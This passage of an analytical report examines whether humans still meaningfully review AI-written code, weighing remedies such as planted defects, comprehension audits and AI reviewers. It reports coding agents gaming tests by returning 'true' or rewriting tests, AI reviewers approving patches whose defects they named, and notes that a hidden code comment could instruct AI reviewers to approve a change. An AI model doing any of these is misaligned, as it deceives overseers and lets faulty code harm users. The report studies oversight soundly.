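Some people at the leading AI companies don't claim to read agent-written code carefully. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore, writes that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of model-driven work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he adds that researchers increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on. The pseudonymous colleague who remembers people reading the code says there is now really no choice but to have another copy of the model read it.

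Anthropic seems to be moving deliberately in the same direction. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a description of the steps by which companies adopt AI and placed Anthropic on the third, pushing toward the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues explain that on the third step, automated reviews and limits on what agents receive replace routine human checking, and people step in only for exceptions. On the fourth, agents start most other agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once.

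The few people who made these statements have reasons to put things strongly. Selsam was writing about the risks of AI, and Cherny works for a company that sells coding agents. Although Selsam is worried and Cherny is enthusiastic, they describe much the same change. These statements are also the only evidence here that clearly concerns people who have stopped writing code. GitHub's records don't show whether a reviewer still programs, and neither survey reports results for people who have stopped. Selsam's remark about losing the ability is a first-hand report of decline, but nobody has tested whether Selsam or anyone in the same position catches fewer defects than before.

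### How reviewers can be suspicious and reviews still be thin

The surveys and the records may describe different people. The reviewers who block doubtful changes answered the questionnaire, while the accounts that merge hundreds of pull requests a quarter produced much of the unreviewed code. A few such accounts can considerably change the totals on GitHub without changing what a typical reviewer does.

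People may also answer surveys according to how they intend to review, and the suspicion of AI-written code they report may have little influence on how they judge a particular change. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Labeling the revision as written by AI or by a person had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In an older experiment, reviewers accepted changes slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine, but that experiment involved 37 students and an automated repair tool that predates today's AI.

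Reviewers could truthfully report working harder and being stricter while reading each line less carefully. Among the regular contributors that Bodkin and colleagues followed, the typical amount of code a person submitted rose to 2.8 times its early 2024 level. If reviewers responded by spending 50% more time on review (an invented figure), each line would get 1.5 ÷ 2.8, or about 54%, of the time it used to get. The records would then show comments thinning out despite the extra effort.

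Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave none, and someone who never opened a file can write "looks good to me". Human reviewers also have less to add if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the minor problems or if agents submit cleaner code. Fewer comments are a reasonable cause for concern when a project's maintainers know that its code hasn't improved and that reviewers haven't moved their discussions elsewhere, but they can't determine either from GitHub's records.

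With agents, much of the discussion has probably moved into the engineer's session with the agent, before the pull request exists. An engineer can correct an agent repeatedly while it writes the refund feature, and the pull request may then attract no comments, just like one from an engineer who typed a single instruction and never looked at the result. Outside researchers counting comments on GitHub cannot tell the two engineers apart, but the companies could, because they hold the session transcripts. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using those transcripts to measure how often and for how long people inspect the output.

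## Ways to keep human reviewers attentive and able

A company could learn from session transcripts that its engineers have stopped inspecting code, but it would still have to get them to start again. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn that the usual fixes, more training or stricter procedures, don't address all the causes of what looks like over-reliance on a computer. A remedy helps only if it addresses the actual failure, which may be that reviewers don't read the code change, don't notice the defect, or don't stop it.

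A few remedies have evidence from code reviewers, but most have evidence only from other trades or laboratory tasks, and one is still a proposal.

| Remedy | Mainly helps people | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | Read | Code reviewers |
| Sending only risky changes to people | Read | Breast screening |
| Accountability | Read | Flight simulators and other laboratory tasks |
| Planted defects | Read and notice | Airport baggage screening |
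| Instructions that name a kind of defect | Notice | Code reviewers |
| Deciding before seeing the machine's opinion | Notice | An online task about meals, radiology |
| Explaining code before accepting it | Notice | Novice programmers |
| Regular coding without AI | Notice | Indirect evidence from other trades |
| An easy way to object | Act | People checking data that an AI extracted |
| Comprehension audits | Notice and act | A proposal, not yet tried |

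### Getting people to read the change

Reviewers in the experiment by Baum and colleagues did better on a small change than on large ones. But splitting up long pull requests doesn't reduce the number of lines to read, so it won't help much unless the company also allows more time for review or merges less code.

People could instead read fewer changes and choose them better, as in the Swedish trial MASAI, where the riskiest mammograms got a second radiologist. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a sorting tool labels 200 of 1,000 changes as risky, and that these include 16 of the 20 faulty ones. If people read only the risky changes, the other four defects get through. If they notice a share *s* of the defects in the risky pile, compared with a share *r* when they read everything, sorting pays off when

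16*s* > 20*r*, or *s* > 1.25*r*

A team that catches half of the defects when it reads everything would therefore have to catch more than 62.5% of the defects in the risky pile. That seems achievable, since the team would have five times as long for each change and defects would be four times as common there.

Sorting changes by risk is the weak point. A refund feature is obviously risky because it pays out money, but a change to how the payment software resends requests might look like routine maintenance. The agent that wrote a change is also a poor judge of its risk, since an agent that had thought of the double refund would probably have added the check. People would still need to read a random sample of the "safe" changes to find out what the sorting misses.

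Many companies hope that making engineers accountable for code will make them read it, because engineers should be careful about what they put their names to. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the effect of accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft, in simulated flights where the automation sometimes misled them. Imposing accountability made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also linked feeling accountable to fewer such errors. But conscientious people may both feel accountable and check carefully, in which case a company can't produce careful checking by announcing that everyone is accountable.

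Some experiments have had better results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. Both reported benefits, but a researcher was present as an authority figure, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The benefits may not carry over to an engineer who approves changes alone every day for years.

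Reviewers' attention may also depend on what they expect to answer for. In a hiring task described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing people's responsibility for the final decision didn't help, but telling them about the system's errors did. A reviewer named on an approval has to answer for it only if the program fails, which may happen months later or never. Asking reviewers each week to explain how they checked one randomly chosen change would hold them accountable sooner, though some would resent it.

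Reminders and second reviewers did no better in an experiment Skitka ran with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. They used an automated aid in a simulated flight task, with six chances for errors of omission and six for errors of commission. Some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Some had learned in training that they must verify its instructions, and others had learned about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them.

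Neither these measures nor having a partner significantly reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Learning about the errors reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. That might help a reviewer dismiss an AI reviewer's false alarm, but not find a fault that nothing has flagged. The partners also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a second reviewer has other work. A company that responds to agents by requiring two approvals may therefore gain less than it expects.

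### Planting defects on purpose

Airports go further than reminders to help screeners notice rare targets. In threat image projection (TIP), the X-ray system inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag's image again with the fake item removed. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle, which is older than airport screening, to a remark Donald Broadbent made in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

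A software company could do something similar with a tool that copies a pull request awaiting review and introduces a fault, for example by deleting the check for an earlier refund. The altered copy would appear in the reviewer's normal queue, but the merging software would block it even if the reviewer approved it. Afterwards the tool would reveal the fault and present the original for review. The AI reviewer would have to examine the altered copy first. If it reported the fault, the test would show only whether the person reads its comments.

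Reviewers wouldn't know which changes were altered, so the results would include changes they approved without opening. The company would therefore be measuring overall P(caught) under working conditions, not only P(noticed if read). Records of which files each reviewer opened could then separate reviewers who didn't look from those who looked and missed the fault.

Airport data suggest that a score on planted items can indicate how well someone detects real ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million planted items that 728 screeners at a European airport encountered over four years. Screeners who found more of them were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study by other researchers found this link in one data set but not in another.

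A score is less useful if it depends mostly on luck. Buser and colleagues measure reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 planted items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which they consider the minimum for a first indication. If a poor score has consequences for someone, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Their data follow a standard formula, in which *r* is the reliability of the original test and *k* is how many times longer the new test is:

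new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If 100 items give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 items and reaching 0.9 takes almost 390. A code reviewer who handles ten changes a day would see one planted defect a week if 2% of the changes contained one. The reviewer would need about two years to see 100, and by then the agent would have changed several times. A team of 20 reviewers would see 100 in five weeks, enough to estimate the team's detection rate to within about ten percentage points. Companies could therefore use planted defects to judge a team or a new procedure, but would struggle to judge individuals fairly.

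Planted defects might also help people find real ones, because they make defects less rare. In the earlier suspicion-score example, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible catches one of the 20 real defects in 1,000 changes. If the company plants another 20 in otherwise sound changes, the best threshold falls from about 72 to 68, and the reviewer catches two or three of the real ones. Planting 80 would raise this to five or six, but the reviewer would then spend 8% of their reviews on fakes and also have to review the original versions of those changes. It might take less time to start the day with a short practice batch in which half of the changes are faulty and the reviewer gets the answers immediately. That would imitate the only remedy that worked in the experiments by Wolfe's group, though it also increased false alarms.

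The planted images may be too easy to recognize as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but the overall effect was small. They estimated that screeners at that airport would have missed 12.8% of the planted items without the artificial-looking images, compared with 11.7% with them.

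Realistic faults might be hard to plant in code. Deleting a line is easier than creating a misunderstanding that runs through four files, so reviewers could just become good at spotting deleted lines. They could also ask another agent to find the planted faults. The test would then no longer measure the reviewers' own attention, although the company might be happy if the agent found real faults too.

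An altered change could also reach the product, so the block on merging has to work every time. A more likely problem is that engineers will resent the planted defects. The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores. Engineers would probably tolerate planted defects more readily if managers saw only the team's results.

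### Helping reviewers notice

Telling reviewers what to look for is better supported by evidence than most other ways of helping them notice defects. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, asking people to look for security problems helped a lot, but adding a checklist didn't help significantly more. A checklist could still supply questions that reviewers wouldn't think of, such as "What happens if this request arrives twice?" The best source for these would be the company's own past failures. A long list would probably do little if people ticked it without reading, like Bainbridge's operators who wrote down numbers without taking them in.

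Reading the tests before the code could help in a similar way, because tests show what the author thought could go wrong. A reviewer who sees no test for a repeated refund request has a reason to check whether the code handles one. But if the agent has changed a test to fit its mistake, reading that test first could lead the reviewer to make the same mistake. It would be safer for the reviewer to list a few situations the feature should handle before reading the tests, and then see whether the tests cover them.

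That is a small version of a more general idea, which is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this on 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a note when it was uncertain. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

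| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that make people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers more than tripled with the three designs that made people think first, but people without AI still did much better. The designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay alone.

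They also seem to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those questions should have raised the overall score by almost five. It rose by only one, which implies that people did roughly five points worse on the rest. If the AI had been wrong on only 2% of the questions, the same two effects would have lowered the overall score by four or five points. Code reviewers might accept that tradeoff for a change to refund code, where a missed defect does far more harm than an unnecessary objection, but not for a change to a button's color.

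People rated the think-first designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of five). They also reported slightly less trust in the AI and less desire to use the system, though chance could explain those two differences. People who liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose review tools based on engineers' preferences might therefore choose the one that made them least careful.

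Radiologists who gave their own rating first still abandoned many correct answers after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Code review has an advantage because it produces a list of comments rather than a single rating. Reviewers could submit their comments before seeing the AI's, and the company could keep both lists. A reviewer's comment about the missing refund check would then stay on record even if the AI hadn't mentioned it. This order should also avoid the problem Tufano and colleagues found, where developers who started from an automated review stayed near the lines it had marked. But reviewers would have to read the whole change unaided and then go through the AI's comments, so this method is worth using mainly for riskier changes.

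Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code takes little effort. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which programmers who knew an AI had written the code checked it better but found the work more demanding. In Strasbourg, radiologists who knew that an AI had already read the images corrected more errors but also dismissed some cancers the AI had found.

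Limits on reviewing time seem less promising. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union lets baggage screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although little research shows how their performance changes over time. Tired reviewers should take breaks, but a break won't help someone spot a defect if they don't know what to look for.

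### Keeping the ability to judge code

None of these measures will help much if reviewers forget how code goes wrong. Having them write some code by hand could prevent this, but one day every two weeks would take a tenth of an engineer's working time. The company would also lose most of what an agent could have produced under the engineer's direction that day. Engineers might see the exercise as a chore and quietly use the agent anyway.

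Training reviewers like baggage screeners would be cheaper than having them write code by hand. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that screeners need regular computer-based training in searching to keep their detection rates high, and international rules require it. Engineers could likewise practice finding known defects in old code changes and see the answers immediately. This would exercise the skill they use in review, whereas hand-coding helps only if writing code keeps people good at judging it, which is plausible but unproven.

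If a company schedules hand-coding, debugging is probably better practice than writing routine functions. The pilots who had stopped practicing could still handle the controls but struggled to work out where they were and what had to happen next. Tracing why a payment went through twice, without AI, would exercise a similar kind of reasoning.

Engineers could also get some practice from the code that agents write, if they had to study it. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested this on 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses. They had up to 90 minutes to build an application for choosing university courses in React, a programming framework that none of them had used professionally. One group worked by hand and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The third used the same model,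 but had to explain in their own words how its code worked before they could add it to their program. A second AI graded each explanation. If the explanation merely restated the code, the second AI asked guiding questions and the person had to try again.

The researcher then removed the AI and inserted a bug. The application now showed a course as added without waiting for the server to confirm it, so the course could vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

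| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on automated tests of the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time (minutes) | 88 | 48 | 65 |
| Failed to repair the bug | 8 of 26 (30.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) | 10 of 26 (38.5%) |

The two AI groups built about equally good programs, but twice as many people in the unrestricted group failed the repair. Allowing for chance, the true gap in failure rates could be from about 14 to 63 percentage points. In the unrestricted group, the six who succeeded had asked the AI an average of 4.2 questions about its code, compared with 0.4 for those who failed. The six chose to ask, as did the people who questioned the AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, so they may have been better programmers to begin with.

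The required explanations may be less effective than they look. A prompt before each piece of code required people in the third group to explain how it handled "state updates", meaning how the program keeps its data and display consistent. The bug was a fault in state updates, so they had practiced explaining the part that later broke, and they might have done less well with a fault elsewhere. The comparison with the hand-coders is also uneven, because the hand-coders had completed only 42% of the requirements and so presumably had less code to search.

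Participants also knew that something was wrong and could see the symptom, while a reviewer of the refund feature would have neither advantage. The experiment is therefore evidence about diagnosing a known fault rather than noticing one. It also ended within two hours, so it can't show whether explaining code preserves a skill. Sankaranarayanan adds that the requirement might only hinder experts who already understand the code.

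A typical participant spent about 14 minutes on the explanations, roughly two minutes on each. At first, 72% of the group found them annoying or an obstacle. But among those who repaired the bug, 64% said the explanations were the only reason they knew where to look. One participant whose explanations merely restated the code failed to repair the bug. At work, people could cheat more easily by having a chatbot write the explanations for them.

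### Giving an objection some force

Small obstacles can discourage reviewers from acting on problems they notice. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. When they had to type the correct figure to flag an error, they accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who favored automation.

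Code reviewers face a much larger version of this obstacle if their team expects them to prove that a defect exists or propose a repair. Reviewers could object more easily if one click held a change until the engineer who directed the agent responded. This would also help the reviewer who senses something wrong with the refund code but can't yet say why. It would also cause more false alarms, so the company would need to track how many objections turn out to be right. Reviewers also need time to pursue a doubt, and a manager with a deadline shouldn't be able to overrule them quietly.

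Bodkin and colleagues want a stronger version, in which a company has to stop work that its people can't explain. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose an important piece of work, which may include many pull requests. The experts study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice. For up to 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display things but not to answer. If they learned something only after approving the work, they must say so.

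No single person has to know everything, but for each important aspect, somebody must. The audit requires a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and a reasonable familiarity with the results. It doesn't require anyone to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. The auditors give one of three grades:

- A pass means that people could answer adequately on every aspect examined.
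- A conditional pass means that they must fill a gap in a less critical area, or one that a departing colleague left, by a deadline.
- A failure means that they lacked an important piece of understanding. The company must pause every release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it.

After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. The people involved could appeal, and the company would not be allowed to punish them for a poor grade. If the meeting didn't take place in time, the work would be on hold until it did.

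Auditing everything would be impossible, so the proposal relies on sampling. Suppose that people don't adequately understand a share *f* of the work. Each randomly chosen audit then has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding nothing wrong. If the audits are independent, all *n* of them find nothing with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If people don't understand 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. If they don't understand 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. For rarer problems, Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors choose some work at random and also look for warning signs, such as large changes with little evidence of human inspection.

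Even if 17 audits find nothing, people may still fail to understand up to about 16% of the work (at 95% confidence). The formula assumes that when auditors examine work that people don't understand, they always recognize it. If they recognize only half of these cases, they need 35 audits instead of 17 to reach 99% in the first example.

No company has yet tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit. At that rate, 90 audits would take about 4,700 hours, which is more than two people work in a year. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but a small software firm couldn't. Failed audits could also delay releases, so managers would have an incentive to choose lenient auditors or weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favor outside auditors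 and, eventually, a legal requirement.

People might cram for the meeting, so the notice is short and the auditors look for evidence of what people understood when they approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more if they know they might be audited, citing research on people who felt accountable. The experiment with pilots gives some reason to doubt this, since imposing accountability on them didn't significantly change how they performed.

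If the pilot found no gaps, that could mean staff understood their work or the audits were too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that the pilot couldn't distinguish between the two. Planted defects could help, because a company that used them alongside the audits could see whether the teams that explain their work well also catch the missing refund check.

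## Handing the checking to machines

The remedies so far try to keep people reviewing code, but another response is to let them stop. The software researcher Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents are now capable enough to make traditional human review unnecessary. Ankit, in *How to Kill the Code Review*, predicts that code review will die in 2026, because even when people wrote all the code, pull requests sat for days and reviewers skimmed them.

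### The case for ending human review

Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge, at lower cost than people. In this view, having people check agent-written code is a dead end, because their checking gives no real assurance and can't keep up. Monperrus also claims that for most routine changes, human review already costs more than it is worth.

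Under the proposal, one agent writes a change and an independent agent reviews it. A person reads a summary of what the agents agreed on and steps in if the agents are unsure or the change is risky. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code that a named person must answer for. The proposal is less drastic than its title suggests, since the refund feature would probably still go to a person.

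The claim that human review is a dead end is partly right. Nobody could have read the Rust version of Bun in 11 days. But to support his claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, Monperrus cites a 2015 paper about code review at Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed. Better evidence has appeared since, such as the thin review comments on GitHub, and radiologists' trouble spotting cancers that software hasn't marked supports the same conclusion. This evidence suggests that people catch fewer defects than one would hope, not that they catch none. Monperrus's proposed replacement for human review also looks vulnerable, because someone who reads only the agents' summary is like a radiologist who sees the software's all-clear but not the image.

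Whether review is worth its cost depends on the change. In the earlier invented example, a $50 reading that catches half of the defects pays off if a defect would do more than $5,000 of damage and 2% of changes contain one. Suppose an AI reviewer first removes 70% of those defects. Only 0.6% of changes still contain one, so the damage would have to exceed

$50 ÷ (0.006 × 0.5) ≈ $16,700

The figure is about $58,000 if the person notices only one in seven of the remaining defects, as the developers who started from GPT-4's review seem to have done. Monperrus is therefore probably right about code that sets the color of a button but wrong about code that handles refunds.

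Monperrus offers little evidence for the claim that needs the most, that agents can find defects as well as people. The paper's main benchmark measures how often agents fix problems that somebody has already reported, but a reviewer has to find unreported ones. Monperrus lists a proper comparison of agents and human reviewers as future research, and admits that until it is done, claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence".

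Spreading knowledge is harder to hand over. An agent can explain any code on request, but people learn from an explanation only if they ask for it or read it, and a team that no longer reviews code has fewer occasions to do either. Monperrus suggests pair programming and design discussions to make up for this.

### Teams that already ship code nobody has read

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, described a strategy to "not read any of the code written by my agents". Martin relied instead on many kinds of tests and quality measures, including mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the code to check whether the tests fail. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, first wondered how anyone would then know the code was correct, but conceded that reading it had never been foolproof either. Seemann adds that Martin has since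 backed away from this setup.

StrongDM, which makes security software, has handed all checking of its code to machines. Its technology chief, McCarthy (2026), writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The developer Willison (2026) calls this the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, after factories that need no lights because only robots work there.

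Ordinary tests weren't enough for StrongDM because its agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test, and could also rewrite the tests. The team now writes scenarios that describe what a user does and should get, and often stores them outside the codebase. An AI model estimates how often the results would satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services. An imitation payment service would expose the double refund if somebody had thought to make it resend slow requests. McCarthy doesn't report how many defects reach customers.

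A team at OpenAI used Codex to build an internal product of about a million lines of code in five months, none of it handwritten. Lopopolo (2026) writes in *Harness engineering*, "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to". Agents review one another's work until they all approve it. People set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcome. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", before giving most of that work to agents too.

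The team blocks few changes before merging because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produced code slowly. Whether it is responsible also depends on what the product does. An engineer can fix an awkward screen the same afternoon, but if a shop has paid 3,000 customers twice, fixing the code won't recover the money. Lopopolo also doesn't know whether the design of a program built this way will stay coherent over several years.

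Teams that reserve human review for risky changes may also struggle to keep it up. Atomic Object's *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a team that let code merge with only an AI tool's approval, but agreed that people should still look at the riskier changes. Within a few weeks, the team had stopped asking for those reviews. This is only one team, but its agreement was much like the exception Monperrus relies on. A company that wants to keep that exception should probably have its merging software enforce it.

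It is unclear who is responsible when code that nobody read goes wrong. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

### How many defects AI reviewers catch

Two benchmarks from late 2026 differ widely on how many bugs AI reviewers catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* introduces CRBugBench, which tests AI reviewers on 1,000 old changes from open-source projects. Half of the changes contained a bug that a human reviewer had caught before merging, and half contained one that people found only after merging. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs in the first half and 64.2% of those in the second within its five most important comments. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), however,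 the strongest systems found only about a third of the known defects.

| | CRBugBench | CR-Bench-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best models tested | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini |
| What the AI reviewer did | Searched the project and could run code | Reviewed the diff in one go, or also criticized and revised its review |
| Changes | 1,000 in five groups of languages | 174, all in Python |
| When people found the bugs | Half before merging, half after | After merging |
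| Bug counts as found if it appears in | The top five comments | Any comment |

GPT-5-mini was tested on both benchmarks and found almost the same share of the bugs discovered after merging, 33.4% in CRBugBench and 33.7% in CR-Bench-v2. The close match is partly luck. The reviewers in CR-Bench-v2 had less opportunity to explore, which would lower the score, but Pereira and colleagues had also removed defects that a reviewer couldn't infer from the change itself, which would raise it.

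Most of the gap therefore seems to come from newer models and easier bugs. On bugs that people found after merging, Claude Opus 5 caught almost twice as many as GPT-5-mini. It did even better on bugs that human reviewers had caught, presumably because many of those were easier to see. The scores are somewhat uncertain because both studies used AI models to judge whether a comment described the known bug. In CR-Bench-v2, one of these judges agreed with the majority of three human experts on only 72% of a sample, though the experts often disagreed with one another.

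The 64.2% is good evidence for Monperrus, since people had merged every one of those bugs. But the best AI reviewer also missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, which is good evidence for keeping people. The study estimates that a person and the AI together would catch 82.1%, compared with 71.9% for the AI alone. That estimate follows from how the researchers built the benchmark, which credits people with every bug in one half and none in the other:

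(100% + 64.2%) ÷ 2 = 82.1%

A real team's result would depend on how many bugs of each kind it has.

These scores probably overstate AI reviewers' ability in some respects. The models may have seen the public projects, and even the later repairs, during training. On changes from two private codebases at a large company, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public projects. AI reviewers, like people, do worse on large changes and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere, such as the double refund. CRBugBench also doesn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and those that didn't identify a known bug had no effect on its score, whether or not they were correct.

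The best score on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, and a review by Claude Opus 5 cost about $3. A company would be foolish not to use an AI reviewer. It's less clear what the human reviewer should do afterwards.

### Describing a defect and approving it

An AI reviewer can also find a defect and let it through. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches, each at three levels of effort. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The best combination of model and effort still approved 45% of the wrong ones.

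An AI reviewer can notice a defect and still fail to act on it. Across all the combinations, the models approved wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the model's comments named the defect. In another 146 reviews, the models named the defect and rejected the patch, so they approved the patch in 43% of the reviews that named the defect (111 of 257).

The approvals may have been more sensible than they look. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked. Of the six patches where it clearly did, the largest model approved only one at medium or high effort. An AI model judged afterward what the requests required, and no person confirmed its judgments. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose software uses this kind of AI review, although the result doesn't make such review look good.

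An AI reviewer of the refund feature might mention that a repeated request would pay the customer twice, then approve the change because the engineer only asked for refunds to work. Somebody has to decide whether the problem matters, so a company could send a person every approval that comes with a specific concern. That person would have seen 163 of the 290 wrong approvals, but Shen and colleagues didn't analyze the comments on correct patches that the models approved, so we don't know how many of those would also have been sent.

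### Shared blind spots

If one AI reviewer misses too much, a company can add another. How much this helps depends on what the second one catches among the first one's misses. Suppose that each catches 70% of defects by itself. If their misses are unrelated, the second also catches 70% of what the first lets through:

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 91%

Two checkers that each catch 70% of defects would together catch about 18 out of 20 if their misses were independent. If they miss exactly the same defects, the second adds nothing and the pair would catch 14.

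After one AI has reviewed the code, a weaker second reviewer can add more than a stronger one if it catches more of what the first missed. If the first AI catches 70% of defects, a second AI that also catches 70% by itself, but only 20% of the first one's misses, would bring the total to 76%. A person who catches only 40% of defects, but is as likely to catch the ones the AI missed as any others, would bring it to 82%. This may be the best argument for keeping human reviewers, though it weakens if they anchor on the AI's comments or gradually lose the knowledge that lets them catch what it misses.

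An AI reviewer trained on much the same material as the AI that wrote the code may share its mistaken assumptions and so miss the same defects. Two copies of one model certainly share those assumptions. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that, in public records of agents' pull requests with AI reviews, 84% had a review from the same product that wrote the code.

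The independent researcher Zietsman (2026) tested what AI reviewers miss when they are given only the code. Three small experiments each used five functions with one planted bug in each, and each AI reviewer examined every function five times. In the first experiment, Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, all five times.

The other experiments used code that broke the rules of a particular field, and the share of attempts that caught the error ranged from none to all. Claude never caught that a function estimated interest rates by the wrong method, and instead flagged that the data might not be sorted. In the last experiment, four AI reviewers from different companies missed a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes in all 20 attempts. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude wrongly identified the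 swapped values as the official ones in all five attempts, while Gemini caught the error in all five.

A different model can therefore help if it has learned the rule, but not with a shop's unpublished refund policy unless somebody supplies that policy. The experiments covered only 15 functions, chosen to test this idea, so they can't show how common such bugs are. Repeating a review five times adds less evidence than testing five more functions would.

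Evidence from real work is mixed. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's AI reviewer on known problems in the company's code. It found more of them in code written by people than in code written by Codex, which used the same underlying model. The reviewer and Codex may share blind spots, or Codex's mistakes may be harder for anyone to see. The known problems came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the test could not include defects that both reviewers missed. In everyday use the difference was small, with authors changing their code after 46% of the comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of those on people's.

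Monperrus acknowledges the problem and suggests requiring several different models to approve each change. That would catch more defects but also block more good code. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound changes, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will object to 14% of them (1 − 0.95³). Someone could also hide an instruction in a code comment telling the AI reviewers to approve the change. Human reviewers don't have this weakness, and there is no complete defense against it yet.

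### What tests, specifications and proofs can replace

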